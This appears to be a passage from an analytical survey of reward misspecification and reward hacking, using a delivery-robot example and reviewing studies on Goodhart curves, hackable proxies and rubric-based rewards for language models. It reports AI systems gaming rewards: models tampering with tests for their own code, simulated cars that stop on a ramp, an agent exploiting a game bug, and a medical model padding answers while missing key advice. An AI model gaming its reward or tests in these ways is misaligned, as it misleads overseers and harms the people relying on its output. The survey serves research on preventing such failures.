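Xu ran experiments on a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that handles text and images. The prompts concerned safety, human values or general tasks, and each type had its own reward model. Two training runs used the same prompts in the same proportions and differed only in a slight modification to the safety reward model. The resulting models had clearly different scores across a range of safety and human-values benchmarks from outside the training data. A third run used the first run's reward models but left out about 200 prompts that human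 annotators had struggled to classify as unsafe or normal, and the scores again changed substantially.

These results fit the theory, but they might also reflect ordinary variation between training runs. Xu compares single models and doesn't give the size of the change to the safety reward. Two different software frameworks produced similar training curves and final performance, which suggests that the procedure is fairly repeatable. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show how much the scores vary when the reward stays the same. Testing gradually larger changes to the reward would show whether behaviour jumps or drifts. The third run is also harder to interpret because removing prompts changes both the situations the model learns from and the balance between its rewards.

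Xu extends the theory to several rewards by assuming that the model in effect maximises a weighted sum of them, with weights that depend on the prompt and add up to 1. A change in one reward model then changes the sum by at most the same amount, so the earlier results still apply. The weights must stay fixed while the rewards change, which is a strong assumption for a model that learns from all the rewards together.

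Much of the paper's other evidence reinterprets experiments by other groups. Fu and colleagues studied Qwen models trained to solve mathematical problems with a reward for correct answers. After training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 28.4% of the problems, up from 13.6%, but the share of answers that met every constraint in the user's request fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. Xu's explanation is that many policies earned the same reward and training selected one of them. A simpler explanation is that the reward gave no credit for following instructions, so training weakened that skill. This could happen gradually, even if no policies were tied.

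Aggarwal and Welleck trained a model to write solutions of a requested length. It got 1 point for a correct answer and lost 0.0003 points for every token, or piece of a word, by which it missed the target. The model learned to control the length of its solutions and still solved problems well. Missing the target by about 3,300 tokens cancels the reward for a correct answer, so although Xu calls the penalty a tie-breaker, it is a substantial second objective for long solutions. Its success therefore doesn't show that a very small term can transform behaviour.

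Several of the remaining cases, including models that tampered with the tests for their own code, mainly concern features that the reward omitted or measured badly. Xu acknowledges that nobody knows how much the reward changed in one of these cases, or in a study that varied the mixture of training data. Xu also argues that the direction of a change matters more than its size. This is true when policies are tied, but the argument makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any large shift in behaviour can then count as evidence for it.

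The mathematics is sound, but the empirical support for it is thin. The examples show convincingly that changing a reward can change a model's behaviour in unwanted ways, but not that a small change in a weight pushed a model over a threshold. Xu lists the lack of systematic empirical validation among the paper's limitations.

### Reusing old policies under new weights

A designer who corrects a weight doesn't always have to train again from scratch. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, store a policy's feature expectations separately for each state and each first action. These lists, called successor features, give the expected discounted total of each feature if the agent takes that action and follows the policy from then on. With ψ for the list, the value of an action under any weights is

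$$Q^\pi_w(s,a)=\psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w.$$

When the weights change, the agent only has to repeat this multiplication. It can do this for every stored policy and then take the action with the highest value under any of them. Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement and prove that, with exact values, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy.

Suppose the robot has stored only its policy for a c of 10, which takes route A. The successor features also cover other first moves, such as setting off along B and then following the old policy from there. If the old policy would continue along B to the customer, the successor features for that move are 14 minutes and 0.10 near-misses. When the designer raises c to 50, the robot compares costs of 25, 19 and 23 and switches to B without further training.

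The method can fail if, after the first move, the old policy would act differently from the best policy for the new weight. Suppose B has a shortcut through a crowded lobby, which makes the trip 12 minutes with 0.28 near-misses. At a c of 10, the shortcut costs 14.8 and staying on B costs 15, so the old policy would take the shortcut. The stored list for setting off along B therefore describes the route through the lobby, which costs 26 at a c of 50. The robot picks C instead, with a regret of 4. A stored policy trained at a c of 60 would have prevented this error, because it stays on B.

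Barreto and colleagues prove that the loss depends on how close the new weights are to the nearest weights with a stored policy:

$$\text{loss}\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\,\min_j\lVert w-w_j\rVert+\epsilon\Big).$$

Here φ_max is the largest length of the feature vector on any step, w_j are the weights for stored policy j, and ε is the largest error in the estimated values. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) measures the gap between two tasks directly, as the largest difference δ between their rewards, which also works when the rewards aren't exact weighted sums of the features.

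The simplest version of the argument assumes the agent keeps its old policy when the reward changes. If the reward changes by at most δ at each step, no policy's value changes by more than δ/(1 − γ). The policy that is best under the new reward can gain that much and the old policy can lose that much, so the old policy's value is at most 2δ/(1 − γ) below the best.

These guarantees are looser when they use less information. Suppose the robot chooses a route in a single decision, using the policy for c = 10, when the true c is 50. If it keeps taking A, the actual regret is 6. The earlier bound gives 40 × 0.20 = 8, because it uses the difference between the two policies. The largest change in any route's reward is 40 × 0.30 = 12, and the bound based on it is twice that, or 24. The formula with φ_max gives about 1,760, because it multiplies the error in the near-miss weight by the length of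 the whole feature vector, and most of that length comes from route C's 22 minutes.

In practice the method did much better than we would expect from such numbers. In one test by Barreto and colleagues, an agent collected three types of object on its way to a goal in a simulated four-room building. The reward for each type changed to a random value between −1 and 1 every 20,000 steps, making 250 tasks in total. Agents with successor features got more than twice the average return of a rival method that also reused old policies, and the rival got about twice the return of ordinary learning. In a second test, a simulated arm trained to reach 4 of 12 targets also got better at reaching the other 8.

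A designer could use the bound to build a library of policies that covers all plausible weights. This is practical for one or two uncertain weights, but the number of policies grows quickly as more are added. If 10 evenly spaced values are enough for one weight, a full grid for eight weights needs 100 million policies. Optimistic linear support reduces the work by repeatedly choosing the weights at which a new policy could most improve the current set. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) combines this method with stored successor features. The result is in effect one policy that takes both the state and the weights as input.

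### When training stops short of the best policy

The regret bound assumes that the agent has found the best policy for the weights it was given. Suppose the learned policy falls short of the best possible proxy reward by η. Then ŵ·(μ\* − μ̂) can be as large as η, and the bound becomes

$$\text{regret}\le(w^*-\hat w)\cdot(\mu^*-\hat\mu)+\eta.$$

The second term can account for all of the regret. The robot that never tried route B and settled for C had the correct c of 50, but its η and its regret were both 4. The bound still applies to a neural network that can't represent every policy if we measure both the shortfall and the regret against the best policy the network can represent.

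Imperfect training also turns each threshold into a range. If training can settle on a route that scores up to one minute worse than the best, the robot may take either A or B at any c between 15 and 25, and either B or C between 87.5 and 112.5. Within these ranges, two runs with the same weights can end on different routes. Xu points out that real training constantly adds noise, because each update uses a small random sample of data, and that this noise can keep switching a policy between nearly tied options. For reused policies, the corresponding term is 2ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the error in the estimated values, so at a γ of 0.99 the guarantee weakens by 200 times that error.

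Stopping training early can also hide a jump in the policy. Suppose the robot chooses only between A and B, starting at 50% for each. It learns by gradient ascent on a single number, moving it a little at each step in the direction that raises the expected reward. After 10 steps of size 1, the robot takes B on 62% of trips if c is 21 and on 38% if c is 19. After 1,000 steps, the shares are about 99% and 1%. The threshold is the same for both training lengths, but a designer who tested the two weights with short runs would see only a moderate difference.

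None of the theorems about optimal policies specify which situations the agent will meet while it learns. Xu's analysis applies to policies that are optimal in every state, but training shapes behaviour only in the states the agent visits and in others its network treats as similar. Two weights in the same region can therefore produce policies that agree on familiar routes but differ in a part of the building neither robot explored.

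One way the designer can detect such failures is to check the direction of change, because raising c never increases near-misses under the best policies. If the designer raises c from 50 to 80 and the retrained robot has more near-misses, averaged over enough trips in the same building, then at least one of the two training runs missed its optimum. The designer should find out which one before changing c again.

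## When does an imperfect reward turn into a Goodhart failure?

Suppose we add a route D to the delivery robot's map, which crosses a school playground and takes 6 minutes. Children run up to the robot from the sides, where its sensor can't detect them, so the log contains no near-misses on D, although each trip has two on average. The designer has correctly set c, the penalty in minutes for one near-miss, to 50.

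| Route | Minutes | Recorded near-misses | Real near-misses | Proxy cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 25 | 25 |
| B | 14 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 19 | 19 |
| C | 22 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 23 | 23 |
| D | 6 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 106 |

The robot takes D, with a regret of 87. On the original three routes, regret can't exceed 6 for any non-negative c, because the worst route, A, costs only 6 more than B. The blind spot also produces a Goodhart failure. A robot that hasn't yet found D takes B. When it finds D, it switches, and its proxy cost falls from 19 to 6 while its true cost rises from 19 to 106.

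Raising c doesn't help. The proxy cost of D is 6 at any c, because c multiplies a zero, and a higher c only raises the proxy costs of the other routes, which are already at least 10. The robot would leave D if c fell below about −13, but it would then take A because of A's near-misses. The designer needs a better sensor or a new feature that responds to the playground, such as minutes spent among children.

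The earlier bound on regret applies here if we treat unrecorded near-misses as a separate feature whose weight is 0 when it should be −50. Route D has two more unrecorded near-misses than route B, so the bound is 50 × 2 = 100, and the actual regret is 87.

### When wrong weights alone do serious damage

The limit of 6 depends on the routes available on the map. Suppose the robot could also cut across a busy junction in 1 minute, with 5 near-misses per trip, all of them recorded. The true cost of that route is 251. If the designer sets c to 1, its proxy cost is 6, and the robot chooses it over A, B and C with a regret of 232. Misweighting can therefore do more harm than a blind sensor if some option is extreme on the underweighted feature. However, the designer can fix misweighting by changing the weight, which would not fix a blind sensor. Here, any c above about 1.9 rules out the junction.

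If a feature can grow without limit, the regret may have no upper bound. This can happen through repetition, because an agent can collect the same small reward at every step. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a three-state example. The agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state that gives a reward of −1, and reaches a goal state that gives a reward of M. It then returns to the common state and must wait a long time before trying again.

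Suppose M is 100 and the average wait is 100 steps. A full cycle takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. If the proxy gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 instead of −1, completing cycles earns about 1.03 per step under the proxy, but standing still in the intermediate state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get.

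The proxy has a separate weight for each state, and only one is wrong. The switching threshold for that weight is just under 1, so an error of 2 is enough to produce the worst policy in a task where the goal is worth 100.

Designers can easily make this mistake when they reward useful intermediate steps to speed up learning. Potential shaping would avoid it, because the agent would earn nothing for staying in the intermediate state. Learning a reward from people's answers can lead to the same error. Marklund and colleagues consider people who compare single steps and take into account what each step will lead to. If the software is designed as though these people judge only the immediate reward, it learns the long-term value of each state and uses it as a reward, even with unlimited data.

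The proofs that such an error leads to the worst policy cover only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble when the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and it is easy to stay in a state that is useful but unrewarding. They leave a general proof to future work.

### Leaving a concern out altogether

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a proxy omits something people care about. In its model, the world has several attributes, and people's utility rises with each of them, but a resource constraint prevents all the attributes from rising together. The robot's proxy depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot increases the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

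If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy, and get a higher score. That minimum might be tolerable, but the main theorem shows when it is not. The theorem assumes that the feasible states above any given level of utility form a compact set, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under that assumption, optimisation ends below any given level of utility, however low, if some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

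Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system that should balance advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. As the system optimizes the proxy, utility rises at first and later falls. The constraint doesn't quite fit the theorem that the example is meant to illustrate. Squares of negative numbers are positive, so pushing diversity far below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. The proxy is highest when the two omitted attributes are zero, which leaves a utility of 14.1 out of a possible 20.

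The theorem does apply if the exponentials of the four attributes, instead of their squares, must sum to at most 4. The best state then has all four attributes at zero. The table below shows what happens when the proxy gives revenue, engagement and diversity the correct weight of 1 but gives well-being a smaller weight. The last row assumes that well-being cannot fall below −100.

| Weight on well-being | Each other attribute | Well-being | True utility |
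|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | −0.56 | −0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | −2.05 | −1.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | −4.32 | −3.47 |
| 0 | 0.29 | −100 | −99.1 |

Even a weight a hundred times too small prevents most of the damage here. As well-being falls, each further unit lost frees fewer resources, so even a small penalty eventually stops the robot from reducing it further. A designer who is unsure how much well-being matters should still include it with a rough weight. A small c doesn't protect the delivery robot in the same way, because the robot has only a few routes and the trade-offs between them don't worsen gradually. With c = 1, it still takes route A, as it would with c = 0.

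The theorem also assumes that every omitted attribute competes for resources with the ones in the proxy, which is often false. For example, a robot whose reward omits noise has no reason to be noisy unless noise makes it faster. The result describes the end of optimisation, so a designer can't use it to predict how soon the decline begins. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the decline can be avoided if the robot leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, or if people keep updating the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time. Their guarantee for updating also requires that the robot move slowly between updates and not waste resources.

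### Almost every proxy is hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al.) makes far weaker assumptions about the environment. It calls a pair of rewards hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. If a pair is unhackable, increasing the proxy reward never reduces the true reward.

They prove that, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, two rewards are unhackable over all stochastic policies (policies that may randomise) only if one reward is constant or both rank all policies identically. The abstract of their paper simplifies the result by leaving out the second, obvious case.

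The reason is that randomising between policies creates new ones in between. Suppose the true c is 50 and the designer uses 49. Some two mixtures of routes A, B and C differ by 0.99 minutes and 0.02 near-misses, with the slower one safer. The safety gain is worth 1 minute when c is 50, so the slower mixture is better, but only 0.98 minutes when c is 49, which makes the faster one better. We can find such a pair for any error in c, however small.

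But these two mixtures differ by only a hundredth of a minute in true cost, and a robot trained with c at 49 still takes B, with zero regret. The definition treats the error of 1 in c and the blind sensor on route D alike, although their regrets are 0 and 87. It also counts pairs in which training would never find the policy with the higher true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

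The result still holds if we consider only policies whose proxy reward is within some small distance of the best, because that set also includes a continuous range of mixtures. It no longer holds for a finite list of policies. If the robot must commit to A, B or C, then any c between about 43 and 100 ranks them exactly as the true reward does. At exactly 100, the proxy ranks B and C equally but doesn't reverse any ranking, so the proxy and true reward are still an unhackable pair.

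With finite lists of policies, Skalse and colleagues can examine how wrong a proxy's weights can be before it becomes hackable. In another version of their room-cleaning example, the proxy counts each of the three rooms as 1. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the first two rooms, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the third, worth 3.

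The paper concludes that rewards learned from data are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized". Hackability follows from the theorem, but the claim about safety needs evidence about the size of the loss, which the theorem doesn't provide. The paper also warns that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

### The geometry of Goodhart's law

People often picture Goodhart's law as a curve in which the true reward rises with training, reaches a peak and then falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains this curve using geometry. It represents each policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which the policy takes each action in each state. The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, and a reward is a direction in that space.

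Training moves the policy roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the polytope, the policy can move in a straight line, and the true reward rises as long as its angle with the proxy is less than 90°. When the policy reaches a face of the polytope, it has to slide along that face. The new direction still raises the proxy, but it may lower the true reward.

The robot's choice of route is a single decision, so its occupancy measure is its share of trips on each route. Suppose it chooses between A, B, C and the useless 46-minute route, which has a true cost of 47. The designer has set c to 10 by mistake, and the robot starts by choosing at random.

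| Point in training | A | B | C | 46-minute route | Proxy cost | True cost | Angle between the rewards from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 24.1 | 28.5 | 19° |
| 46-minute route dropped | 38% | 35% | 27% | 0% | 16.2 | 22.3 | 91° |
| C dropped | 56% | 44% | 0% | 0% | 13.9 | 22.4 | 180° |
| End | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13.0 | 25.0 | |

At first, most of the improvement comes from avoiding the 46-minute route, which scores very badly under both rewards. Once the robot stops taking that route, the rewards disagree on all the remaining choices. The error in the weight is the same throughout training, but it does little harm while the robot can still improve by avoiding the 46-minute route. A designer who watched only the first part of training would see the true cost fall by 6 and might reasonably trust the proxy.

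Karwowski and colleagues looked for such drops in small grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with a second random one, and used exact planning with varying amounts of randomness to represent different degrees of training. The true reward dropped from its peak in 19.3% of 30,400 combinations. This rate depends on how they generated the proxies, so it can't be used to estimate how often real reward functions fail. The final policy can also be poor without a drop, because the true reward can rise steadily and level off well below its maximum.

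The geometry suggests a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Training should stop before the first step for which

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1})-J(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert R\rVert.$$

J is the expected proxy return and η is the occupancy measure, so the left-hand side is the gain in proxy return per unit of distance the occupancy measure moves. ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy reward after removing any part that no policy can affect. When the gain falls below the threshold, further training would lower the return under some possible true reward within the angle θ of the proxy.

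In the robot example, the gains per unit of distance in the three stages are 1, 0.26 and 0.05 times ‖R‖. With θ set to 19°, the threshold is sin 19°, or about 0.32, times ‖R‖, so training stops once the robot has dropped the 46-minute route, when the true cost is lowest. If an overconfident designer had set θ to 2°, the threshold would have been 0.03 times ‖R‖ and the robot would have gone all the way to A.

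The rule can also stop training when the proxy is perfect. If c had been 50 but the designer still allowed for an angle of 19°, the robot would have stopped after abandoning the 46-minute route, with a true cost of 22.1 instead of 19. In the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, early stopping prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. They recommend it mainly where avoiding a drop is essential. Early stopping also requires a bound on the angle, which may be as hard to estimate as the weights for someone who doesn't know the true reward.

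### Low error and high regret

A learned reward can pass a test of its predictions on fresh data and still lead to a bad policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) shows that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model meets that level and still leads to a policy with high regret.

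Both parts of this result apply to route D. Suppose one trip in a thousand in the test data crosses the playground, and the designer knows the true cost of every trip. The blind sensor makes D look 100 minutes better than it is, so the average error is 0.1 minutes per trip, about half a percent of a typical cost. The robot still takes D every time, with a regret of 87.

For a proxy to rank D above B, its errors on those two routes must add up to at least 87 minutes. If D accounts for one trip in a thousand and B for many more, the average error must be at least 0.087 minutes, so any smaller average guarantees that the robot avoids D. If D accounted for one trip in a million, the average error would have to be a thousand times smaller to give the same guarantee. If the data didn't include D, no average error would be small enough.

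Training makes the effects of reward errors worse by changing which situations a robot encounters. A route that was rare in the data becomes the robot's only route once the proxy reward ranks it highest. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* finds that similar mismatches can persist even when training penalises departures from a reference policy.

### Nine proxies in four simulators

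Pan and colleagues ran what Skalse and colleagues believe was the first peer-reviewed study to focus specifically on reward hacking. They designed nine flawed proxies for the true reward in four simulated tasks: controlling autonomous cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and measured the true reward each network earned.

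| Task | What was wrong with the proxy | Kind of error | True reward fell as networks grew? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on acceleration | Weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on lane changes | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too small a penalty on harm to health | Weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weight | No | No |
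| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Feature | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | No political cost | Feature | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Feature | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Feature | Yes | No |

Misweighting caused harm in one of four cases, and a wrong feature or scope caused harm in four of five. This fits the theory, but nine cases are too few to establish a difference. If the five harmful cases were distributed at random among the nine proxies, at most one would be a misweighting about one time in six. The researchers also chose the size of each weight error, and a larger error might have made a harmless case harmful.

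The count also depends on whether "more optimisation" includes longer training as well as larger networks. The paper's table marks the Riverraid misweighting case as harmless, but it seems to record only the effect of network size. According to the paper's text, both rewards rose at first in this case, and then longer training lowered the true reward. If we include training time, misweighting did harm in two cases out of four.

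The traffic results are similarly puzzling. For a separate test, one of the researchers labelled trained policies as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards. The researcher judged 7 of 10 policies problematic under a misweighted proxy for merging traffic, and 9 of 12 under one for a bottleneck. If these are the two traffic misweightings in the table, most of the labelled policies were problematic even in the supposedly harmless case.

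#### The car that would not merge

In the clearest example, cars on a ramp try to join a busy highway. The true reward depends on commute times, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars they controlled on the ramp.

Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges and everyone slows to 28 metres per second, the average speed is 28. If it parks and the others travel at 30, the average is 28.5, so parking raises the proxy. Average speed and commute time usually measure the same thing when every car is moving, but a parked car lowers the average speed by at most one-twentieth, while its commute grows for as long as it stays there.

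In four of the cases, the behaviour changed suddenly. Once the networks passed a certain size, the proxy reward jumped and the true reward dropped. Pan and colleagues call these changes phase transitions. The delivery robot's behaviour also changes suddenly when it discovers route D. The reward weights stay the same, but the robot can now find the policy with the highest proxy reward. Such changes are hard to predict from smaller networks, because a policy that a network can't yet find has no effect on its behaviour. The paper also tests methods for detecting these shifts.

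In the pandemic case, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, which the proxy rewarded. But it also put strict rules in place before the public could see much illness, which the true reward penalized as politically damaging.

Changes other than network size also lowered the true reward. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent choose its acceleration more precisely, the true reward fell. In the pandemic simulation, testing more of the population gave the agent better information, but the true reward fell slightly. The proxy reward stayed about the same in both cases, so a designer who watched only the proxy would have missed the decline.

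#### What counts as the true reward?

The insulin case is less convincing as a failure. The proxy measures the patient's health risk, and the true reward is the expected cost of treatment for a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive even with fewer hospital visits. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. Many people would call the larger networks' treatment an improvement.

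*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same simulator but reverses the roles. Its proxy prioritizes saving money, and its true reward is a standard measure of health risk. This choice seems more natural, but the reversal shows that such a result depends on which of two conflicting aims the researchers treat as the real one. A patient who cares about both health and money would need a reward that weighs one against the other.

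The Riverraid proxy with a penalty for shooting had the opposite problem. The true reward was the game's score, which players normally earn by destroying enemies. Larger networks shot less but flew better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, so the score didn't fall and the table lists this proxy as harmless. Yet some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could avoid both shooting and dying.

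### Why a positive correlation gives little protection

These failures can occur even when the proxy correlates strongly with the true reward. Pan and colleagues ran each of their policies 30 times and measured the correlation between the proxy and true rewards. In most cases it was strongly positive, even where the true reward had fallen. The correlation was lower for fully trained policies than for policies from the first 1% of training, but still high. Only average speed in the merging task had a negative correlation with the true reward.

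Runs of the same policy differ mainly because of chance. On a busy day, the delivery robot takes longer on route A and also has more near-misses, so the true cost and the proxy cost rise together for any positive c. That correlation doesn't help us choose between routes A and B.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) made correlation part of the definition of reward hacking. They start from a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving, and require the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that this policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy then yields a lower true reward than the base policy does. This definition excludes proxies that were never reasonable and the trivial reversals that make almost every pair hackable.

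They found this pattern in the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators, in a small grid world, and in a language model trained on a reward learned from human preferences. In each setting, the two rewards were correlated under the base policy, the correlation broke down during optimisation, and the true reward ended up below its starting level. The correlation apparently depends on the driving policy, since average speed and commute time were clearly positively correlated under the model of human driving, whereas Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation for their merging policies.

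A high correlation under the base policy doesn't limit the regret either. Suppose the base policy picks A, B or C at random. If the designer sets c to 15, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.07, and the robot takes A, with a regret of 6. With c at 50 and the blind sensor, the correlation is 1, because the sensor works on all three routes. But the robot then finds D, and its regret is 87.

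Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They work out the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation with the proxy. The correlation limits how bad that reward can be in places the base policy visits, but the reward can be arbitrarily bad in places the policy never visits.

These later studies give clearer definitions and better explain why the failures happen, but they provide less evidence about how common the failures are. Laidlaw and colleagues and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* both reuse simulators from Pan and colleagues, so their results are not independent samples of the reward functions that designers write. The grid world in the 2025 paper is closer to route D. The agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can enter a sprinkler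 state that makes all the tomatoes look watered when they are dry. In that state, the proxy reward is positive and the true reward is zero.

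## What happens when language models are trained on weighted criteria?

No simple formula measures how good a language model's answer to a medical question is, so developers often write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and have a second language model judge whether the answer meets them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this method that many later studies build on.

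For each training prompt, a strong language model reads a reference answer and writes a rubric, with an average of 7.5 criteria. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 answers to the prompt. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, then gives each answer a verdict c_j on each criterion, 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

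Dividing by the total weight keeps every reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with the average for the 16 answers. It then adjusts the model to make above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely, and the cycle repeats with new answers.

The rubric writer labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake to avoid), and Gunjal and colleagues gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The rubric writer had also supplied its own numbers, from 5 for essential criteria down to 1 or 2 for optional ones, with −1 or −2 for pitfalls. On that scale, a pitfall counts at most 40% as much as an essential criterion, but under the training weights it counts 90% as much. As with the designer's ratings of "very important", the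 labels didn't determine how much one criterion should count relative to another.

One of the published rubrics concerns how much sodium bicarbonate a patient should get in the first four hours of treatment. Its two essential criteria are the correct formula and a recommended dose of about 150 units. Three important criteria, one optional criterion and one pitfall bring the total weight to 5.3. An answer that recommends 400 units but meets every other criterion gets a reward of 4.3/5.3 = 0.81. A short answer that recommends 150 units and explains that correcting the problem too quickly is risky gets only (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9)/5.3 = 0.49, so training would favour the answer with the wrong dose.

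Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. They compared it with implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation did best overall. Compared with training on a judge's ratings without a rubric, it improved scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. They found that fixed weights were easier to interpret but could be brittle and hard to tune. In implicit aggregation, the judge still trades one criterion against another, but it does so internally, so a designer can't see or correct the relative weights.

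### Minor criteria can outweigh an essential one

Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion weighted 1.0 and four optional ones weighted 0.3 each. An answer that meets only the essential criterion scores 1.0 out of 2.2, or 0.45, while one that meets only the four optional criteria scores 1.2, or 0.55. Any weighted sum has this compensation problem, and long rubrics make it worse because they offer more ways to make up for missing an essential criterion.

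Raising the essential weight to 1.3 would fix this rubric, but adding a fifth optional criterion would bring the optional total to 1.5, which again exceeds the essential weight. A criterion's weight must exceed the sum of all the others to guarantee that they can't make up for failing it, and at most one criterion in a rubric can meet that condition. The ratio of four optional criteria to one essential one is also unusually high. Across the medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, optional criteria carry only about 9% of the total weight. Important criteria carry about 33%, and two of them, with a combined weight of 1.4, outweigh an essential one.

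Models tend to learn these substitutes during training because they are easy. In an example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a reminder to stay hydrated can earn as much credit as a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care. The model can already write the reminder, but deciding correctly requires clinical reasoning that it doesn't reliably have.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer clearly states that the patient needs emergency care. Training with a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained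 model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which required the answer not to bury the referral in a mass of text.

The same incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and had the judge score them again. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about the same as the roughly one-point change from a paraphrase.

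### Criteria that must all hold

One response is to put the criteria into groups and pay for a group only when the answer meets every criterion in it. If W_k is the total weight of the criteria in group k, the reward is

$$r=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in k}c_i}{\sum_k W_k}.$$

Grouping changes how much the model gains by improving on each criterion. Suppose a group contains the decision about urgency, which the model gets right 20% of the time, and two reminders, each of which it includes 90% of the time. The three criteria have equal weights, and the model's successes on them are independent. In a plain sum, raising the probability of success on any one of them by one percentage point adds about 0.33% of the group's weight to the expected reward. In an all-or-nothing group, the same increase adds 0.2 × 0.9 × 1% = 0.18% for a reminder and 0.9 × 0.9 × 1% = 0.81% for the decision.

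*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares this with other changes to the reward. Each result for a trained model is an average of three runs.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
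| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Groups rewritten, with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

A failure clause names something, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels a group's credit whatever else the answer contains. Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while changing the weights recovered none. Shortening the answers by 42% hardly helped either, so length alone doesn't explain the loss.

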